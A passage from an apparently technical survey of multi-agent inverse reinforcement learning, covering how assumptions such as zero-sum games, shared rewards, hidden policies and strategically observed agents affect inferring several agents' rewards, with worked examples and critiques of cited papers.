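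The regret calculation also holds the rivals' bids fixed. That is reasonable for a bidder who is one of many, but if a higher bid would have led a rival to raise its own, the bidder could not have obtained the extra clicks at the calculated price. A bidder who kept its bid low for this reason would appear to have regret, or to value clicks less than it does.

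## Which assumptions tie the problems back together?

So far, we have mostly assumed that the learner knows how every agent behaves and that the agents' rewards are unrelated. But the agents may be opponents in a zero-sum game or teammates with a common goal, or the learner may see only some of what they do. The learner may then have to infer the rewards together. This can help, because one agent's behaviour becomes evidence about another's reward, but it can also make the problem much harder to solve.

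### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game $R_2 = -R_1$, so a single table has to satisfy both agents' constraints. Take the one-state game in which agent 1 plays U with probability 2/3 and agent 2 plays L with probability 1/4. If $R$ is agent 1's reward, the constraints are

$$\begin{aligned} R(U,L) + 3R(U,R) &= R(D,L) + 3R(D,R), \\ 2R(U,L) + R(D,L) &= 2R(U,R) + R(D,R). \end{aligned}$$

The second equation comes from agent 2. Its rewards are $-R$, but reversing every sign leaves the equation unchanged. One solution is

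| | Agent 2: L | Agent 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: U** | 9 | 5 |
| **Agent 1: D** | 0 | 8 |

We get all the others by multiplying every entry by the same number and adding a constant. This leaves two degrees of freedom in agent 1's reward, where agent 1's own equation left three. The learner now knows that agent 2's choice matters twice as much to agent 1 when agent 1 plays D (a difference of 8) as when it plays U (a difference of 4). Agent 1's behaviour alone could not have shown this. But the multiplier can be negative, so the learner still cannot tell which outcomes agent 1 wants.

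Signs make no difference here, so a learner who assumed that the agents had the same reward would find the same tables. Only an unplayed action could separate the two cases, because it gives an inequality, and reversing the signs reverses that inequality.

The link between the agents adds relatively less information in larger games. If both agents play all of their $k$ actions, the table has $k^2$ entries and each agent contributes $k-1$ equations. With five actions, agent 1's reward has 17 degrees of freedom in a zero-sum game and 21 in a general-sum game. The link also means that an error about one agent affects the reward inferred for the other. If agent 2 plays L a quarter of the time out of habit, its equation is wrong, and a zero-sum analysis then distorts the estimate of agent 1's reward too.

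Barbara and colleagues warn that a learner who has estimated the general-sum feasible set may not be able to get the zero-sum set by keeping only the pairs with $R_2 = -R_1$. Suppose the estimated set contains every pair in the true set except the zero-sum ones. Each missing pair has pairs in the estimated set arbitrarily close to it, so the Hausdorff distance between the two sets is zero, but the estimated set contains no zero-sum pairs to keep. Keeping pairs that are almost zero-sum may let in too many, so Barbara and colleagues treat the two estimation problems separately.

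When agents are noisy, the two agents' equations together can determine the whole table if the learner knows enough about the table's structure. Liao and colleagues use the same linear equations as Blind-IGT, but with a known noise level. If the agents have $m$ and $n$ actions, their behaviour gives $m-1$ and $n-1$ equations for the $d$ unknown feature weights. The weights are unique exactly when $d$ of these equations are independent.

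For example, suppose agent 1 plays U with probability 0.8, agent 2 plays L a quarter of the time, and the noise level is 1. If the learner knows that the reward is zero at (U,R) and (D,L), then

$$\begin{aligned} \tfrac14 R(U,L) - \tfrac34 R(D,R) &= \ln 4 \approx 1.39, \\ 0.8R(U,L) - 0.2R(D,R) &= \ln 3 \approx 1.10, \end{aligned}$$

so $R(U,L)$ is about 1.0 and $R(D,R)$ about −1.5. Either equation alone would fit infinitely many pairs of values.

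In simulations with two unknown weights, Liao and colleagues found that the error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ as the number of observations $N$ grew from 1,000 to a million. With six weights that the data did not fully determine, the learned table did not converge to the true one, but its equilibrium converged to the true equilibrium.

In a Markov game, the equations determine the Q-function at each step, and the learner subtracts the discounted value of the next state from it to find the reward. Liao and colleagues state that the reward at a given step is unique only if the Q-functions at that step and all later steps are unique. However, their formula uses only the Q-functions at that step and the next, so uniqueness at those two steps is enough. In a simulated game with four states and six steps, ten times as much data reduced the error in the predicted policies from 0.0071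 to 0.0024, but the error in the rewards fell only from 2.46 to 1.44.

### Common rewards and shared parameters

MA-GAIL, the method that appeared earlier as a baseline for other algorithms, lets the user choose how the agents' rewards are related (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018, *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*). Like MA-AIRL, it uses classifiers, and each agent's reward is a classifier's output. In the centralised variant, all agents share one classifier and therefore one reward. In the decentralised variant, each agent has its own classifier. In the zero-sum variant, opposing agents receive opposite rewards.

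The theory behind MA-GAIL starts with a separate problem for each agent. It assumes that the penalty on the rewards is a sum with one term per agent, and that the learned rewards have a unique equilibrium. The learner then looks for a policy for agent $i$ that would produce behaviour like the demonstrations if the other agents followed their experts' policies. In practice, the learner has recordings of the experts but cannot run their policies, so the algorithm runs all the learned policies together and compares the resulting behaviour with the recordings. Each agent's training therefore depends on the other agents' learned policies, even in the decentralised variant.

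Song and colleagues trained one agent at a time with single-agent GAIL, using clones for the other agents, much as IESAR does. This did worse than all three variants of MA-GAIL in competitive tasks. The decentralised variant also learns a separate reward for each agent, so the result does not show that rewards have to be learned jointly. Training against imperfect clones may explain the difference.

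The centralised variant did slightly better than the decentralised one in cooperative tasks, while the decentralised and zero-sum variants often did better in competitive tasks. So assuming a link between the agents' rewards helped when the link was correct. These results concern the agents' behaviour, not the accuracy of the learned rewards.

Agents with different rewards may still share some unknown parameters. In the investment example from the previous section, one firm's behaviour implied that a unit of investment cost between 0.9 and 1.2. If a second firm has the same cost and its behaviour implies a range of 1.1 to 1.5, the cost must lie between 1.1 and 1.2. But if the true costs are 1.0 for the first firm and 1.3 for the second, the combined range contains neither.

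The method of Goktas and colleagues, which minimises the total regret, also works for shared parameters. It is a game between two algorithms. One chooses parameters to lower the regret, while the other searches for the deviation that would gain each agent the most under those parameters. Each deviation is still a single-agent problem because the other agents keep to their observed policies, so only the choice of parameters links the agents. If the regrets are convex in the parameters, this link adds information and the problem remains tractable.

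More information does not guarantee that the method finds the true parameters, though. Goktas and colleagues tested it on 500 simulated markets in which buyers had linear utilities. It found the true budgets every time. When it also had to infer how much the buyers valued each good, it found the true parameters in only 12 per cent of markets, even though the parameters it inferred explained the behaviour well, with the agents' total regret averaging just 0.012.

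### Agents that maximise total value

Lin and colleagues study five problems, and the two for adversarial and coordination equilibria split into a separate problem for each agent. In the other three, which do not split, the agents maximise their total value, either as a team or by playing the Nash or correlated equilibrium with the highest total value.

For a team, the constraints apply only to the sum $r_1 + r_2$. Whatever reward we pick for agent 1, we can find a reward for agent 2 that gives a suitable total. The link therefore removes information, because the team's behaviour tells us only about its total reward and not about either member's individual reward.

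Lin and colleagues use a Gaussian prior to choose among the rewards that fit the observed behavior. Suppose two hunters work as a team and both take hares. Before seeing this, the learner expects sharing a stag to be worth 3 to hunter 1 and 1 to hunter 2, and expects hares to be worth 1 to each. Because the team chose hares, their total for hares must be at least as high as their total for the stag. If the prior treats all the rewards as independent and equally uncertain, the most probable solution changes each of the four by 0.5, so that sharing a stag is worth 2.5 to hunter 1 and 0.5 to hunter 2, and hares are worth 1.5 to each. The learner now believes that hunter 1 prefers the stag and hunter 2 prefers hares, but this difference comes entirely from the prior.

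If the agents instead play the Nash equilibrium with the highest total reward, each agent's own Nash constraints still apply. The learner can also rule out rewards under which another equilibrium has a higher total, and whether one exists depends on both agents' rewards. Suppose again that both hunters take hares. In each of the games below, a hunter gets 1 if both take hares and 0 if it hunts stag alone.

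| | Hunter 1: both hunt stag | Hunter 1: it alone takes a hare | Hunter 2: both hunt stag | Hunter 2: it alone takes a hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Game B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In game A, hunter 1 always does better with a hare, so the only equilibrium is for both to take hares. Game B has the same single equilibrium because hunter 2 always does better with a hare. But in the average game, both hunting stag is also an equilibrium, with a total reward of 6 instead of the 2 they get from hares. The learner must therefore accept A and B but reject their average. Linear constraints cannot do this, because whenever two rewards satisfy them, so does their average. The example shows that no linear conditions exist for this problem, whereas Lin and colleagues say only that none are known.

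They use an approximation instead, choosing rewards that satisfy the Nash constraints and maximise

$$\sum_s \left[V(s) - \lambda\left(y(s) - V(s)\right)\right], \qquad V = V_1 + V_2.$$

Here $y(s)$ is the highest total the agents could get by choosing any joint action once and then returning to their observed policies, or $V(s)$ if that is higher. The value $V$ is a sum over agents, so if $\lambda$ were zero and any extra penalties were also separate, the problem would split into one problem per agent. The term $y(s)$ links the agents because the best joint action depends on both agents' rewards. The result is still a linear programme, so it is easy to solve, but the observed equilibrium is not guaranteed to be the best one under the learned rewards. Lin and colleagues treat correlated equilibria the same way. They also describe the best equilibrium as unique, although in Chicken the two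 equilibria in which one driver swerves tie with a total of zero.

The earlier comparison with the decentralised max-margin method covered only the best Nash equilibrium. The table adds the other cases. It gives the errors in the learned rewards for the first of the two grid games, and the errors for the second are similar.

| What the agents play | Does their own method link the agents? | Error, own method | Error, decentralised method |
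|---|---|---|---|
| Team optimum | yes | 0.0015 | 0.104 |
| Coordination equilibrium | no | 0.026 | 0.085 |
| Best correlated equilibrium | yes | 0.0013 | 0.089 |
| Best Nash equilibrium | yes | 0 | 0.104 |

Their methods did better in every case, including for the coordination equilibrium, where the problem splits by agent. The advantage therefore cannot come only from linking the agents. Knowing the correct solution concept and having a good prior must also help.

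In the soccer game, Lin and colleagues assumed an adversarial equilibrium, in which no agent loses when another deviates. Agent 2's possible deviations therefore restrict agent 1's reward, even though agent 2's reward does not appear in the inequalities. These constraints on agent 1's reward are identical to those in a zero-sum game, so with the same prior for agent 1, both assumptions must give the same estimate of that reward. With their most informative prior, agents using the adversarial and zero-sum rewards won about equally often. With weaker priors, the zero-sum agent was sometimes ahead by up to 13 percentage points, but the constraints cannot be the reason.

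*Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) compared zero-sum inference with single-agent IRL in a soccer game with 800 states. Player A planned with a reward from single-agent IRL, and player B with a reward from zero-sum inference. With two of the three priors, B won every game that had a winner, and with the third it won between 62 and 77 per cent of them.

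These matches do not show how much the link helps on its own, because the single-agent method learned a reward averaged over the opponent's actions, while the zero-sum method learned the full reward table. A simpler version of the game, where rewards depended only on the state, gives a fairer comparison because both methods had the same unknowns and the zero-sum method's only extra information was the opponent's constraints. In that version, the zero-sum method learned rewards that were closer to the true ones overall.

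### When the learner does not know the policies

Suppose the learner sees hunter 1 take a hare but never sees hunter 2. If hunter 2 was hunting stag, hunter 1 must like a hare at least as much as sharing a stag. If hunter 2 was also after a hare, hunter 1 may have wanted to avoid hunting stag alone. The learner could decide between these explanations if it knew that hunter 2 liked hares so much that it always took them. Hunter 2's reward therefore helps the learner infer hunter 1's, because it helps predict the behaviour the learner cannot see.

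Missing data can cause errors even when the learner sees both agents most of the time. Lin and colleagues hid the policies in some of the 72 states of a grid game and assumed that both agents acted at random there. The error rose from zero to 0.05 with one hidden state and to 0.12 with ten. A learner could instead infer the rewards together with an equilibrium, as in the second problem that Goktas and colleagues study. This approach uses the link between the agents to fill in the missing data, but it makes the problem much harder to solve.

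Goktas and colleagues applied this approach to the Spanish electricity market, using data that contained hourly prices and total demand but not each consumer's choices. The resulting model predicted prices with half the mean squared error of ARIMA, a standard forecasting method, although the dates in the paper put 2018 in both the training and test periods. This is evidence that the model can forecast prices, but it does not show that the model recovered the true rewards, because nobody knows what they are.

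Pooling data from several equilibria creates a different problem. The set of Nash equilibria is not always convex, so the average of several equilibria may not be an equilibrium, as in the example of hunters in different villages. Song and colleagues therefore assume a unique equilibrium.

The set of correlated equilibria of a one-shot game is always convex, which suggests a solution. If the learner records what both hunters in a pair do, it can treat the village as a mediator that tells them which animal to hunt. The constraints on hunter 1 are then

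$$R_1(\text{stag},\text{stag}) \ge R_1(\text{hare},\text{stag}), \qquad R_1(\text{hare},\text{hare}) \ge R_1(\text{stag},\text{hare}).$$

The true rewards satisfy both sets of constraints, and the learner finds out more than it would from one kind of village. The constraints also separate by agent, so the learner can infer each agent's rewards separately. If the equilibria are mixed, the pooled constraints may be weaker than those from each equilibrium separately, but they never exclude the true rewards.

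This does not carry over directly to Markov games. The agents may be able to tell from earlier play which equilibrium they are in, in which case none of them responds to the average policy. The learner first has to sort the recordings by equilibrium, which it can do using all the agents' actions, and then the problem decouples again.

Agents may also be wrong about each other. Suppose hunter 2 always hunts stag, but hunter 1 thinks the chance of this is only 20 per cent. Hunter 1 hunts hare, because it expects a payoff of 1 from hare and only 0.4 from stag. A learner that uses hunter 2's actual policy will wrongly conclude that hunter 1 likes a hare at least as much as sharing a stag. The learner should instead use hunter 1's belief about hunter 2.

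*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* describes a way to do this for teammates who get to know each other as they work. The learner starts with a list of reward profiles that an agent might attribute to its teammate. Each time the teammate takes an action $a$, the learner updates the probability $b(m)$ that the agent gives to profile $m$:

$$b'(m) \propto \Pr(a \mid m)\, b(m).$$

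It then runs single-agent IRL for each agent, simulating the teammate according to these beliefs. Because the profiles are fixed in advance, the agents' problems remain separate.

A test of the method used a simulated medic and explorer who had to evacuate victims together. The estimated weights did not converge when the learner assumed that each agent expected its teammate's goals to be the opposite of what they really were. They converged when the learner assumed more reasonable beliefs, even if those beliefs did not include the teammate's true reward.

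The learned weights were not very accurate. The explorer's true weights on answering calls, searching and evacuating were 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The estimates were 0.01, 0.23 and 0.76 when the learner used the medic's true reward, and 0.62, 0.21 and 0.17 when it used beliefs that included this reward as one possibility. In both cases, the explorer's behaviour under the learned weights was still close to the demonstrations.

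Since the results depend on the list of profiles, the paper suggests adding the learned rewards to the list and repeating the process. This could improve the list, but it would also link the agents' learning problems, because a new estimate of the medic's reward would change what the explorer might believe about the medic, and so change the estimate of the explorer's reward.

### Agents that know they are being observed

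An agent may also change its behaviour because it knows someone will draw conclusions from that behaviour. Suppose two hunters have always taken hares, and hunter 1 wants to show that it would rather share a stag. It hunts stag alone for a day, and hunter 2 joins it from the next day on. Hunter 1 earns nothing on the first day and 2 per day afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is worth 18 in total, whereas taking hares forever would be worth 10. A learner who looks only at the first day will think hunter 1 enjoys hunting stag alone.

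If the learner knows how hunter 2 draws conclusions, it can include hunter 2's beliefs in the state, and hunter 1 again faces a single-agent problem. This is harder when the agent is trying to influence the learner itself. How the learner should interpret an action depends on why the agent chose it, which depends on how the agent expects the learner to interpret it. The two therefore have to find an equilibrium of a new game whose states include the learner's beliefs.

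*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and others, 2016) studies the cooperative case, where a robot tries to help a person whose reward it does not know. Because they share this goal, the person has a reason to choose actions that show the robot what the reward is. Linking the two agents' problems can then add information, but it makes the combined problem harder to solve.

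An opponent has a reason to do the opposite. Suppose a poacher can earn 3 per day in area A or 2 per day in area B, and earns nothing in an area with a patrol. The rangers watch for one day, then permanently guard the area that the poacher visited. With $\gamma = 0.9$, starting in A is worth $3 + 9 \times 2 = 21$ to the poacher and starting in B is worth $2 + 9 \times 3 = 29$, so the poacher starts in B and the rangers guard the wrong area. If the rangers expected this and guarded the area that the poacher did not visit, the poacher would do better to start in A. The rangers cannot use a fixed rule to infer the poacher's preference from the first visit, because the poacher can exploit any rule they choose.

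*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2019) models this situation as a zero-sum Markov game in which only one agent knows the rewards. The informed agent has to weigh what it gains by using its knowledge against what its actions reveal. The paper breaks the game into a sequence of one-stage games that depend on what the uninformed agent believes, and computes approximate equilibrium strategies for both agents. In this setting, the link between the agents' problems makes the problem harder to solve. It can also reduce what the learner learns, because the informed agent may deliberately hide its goals.
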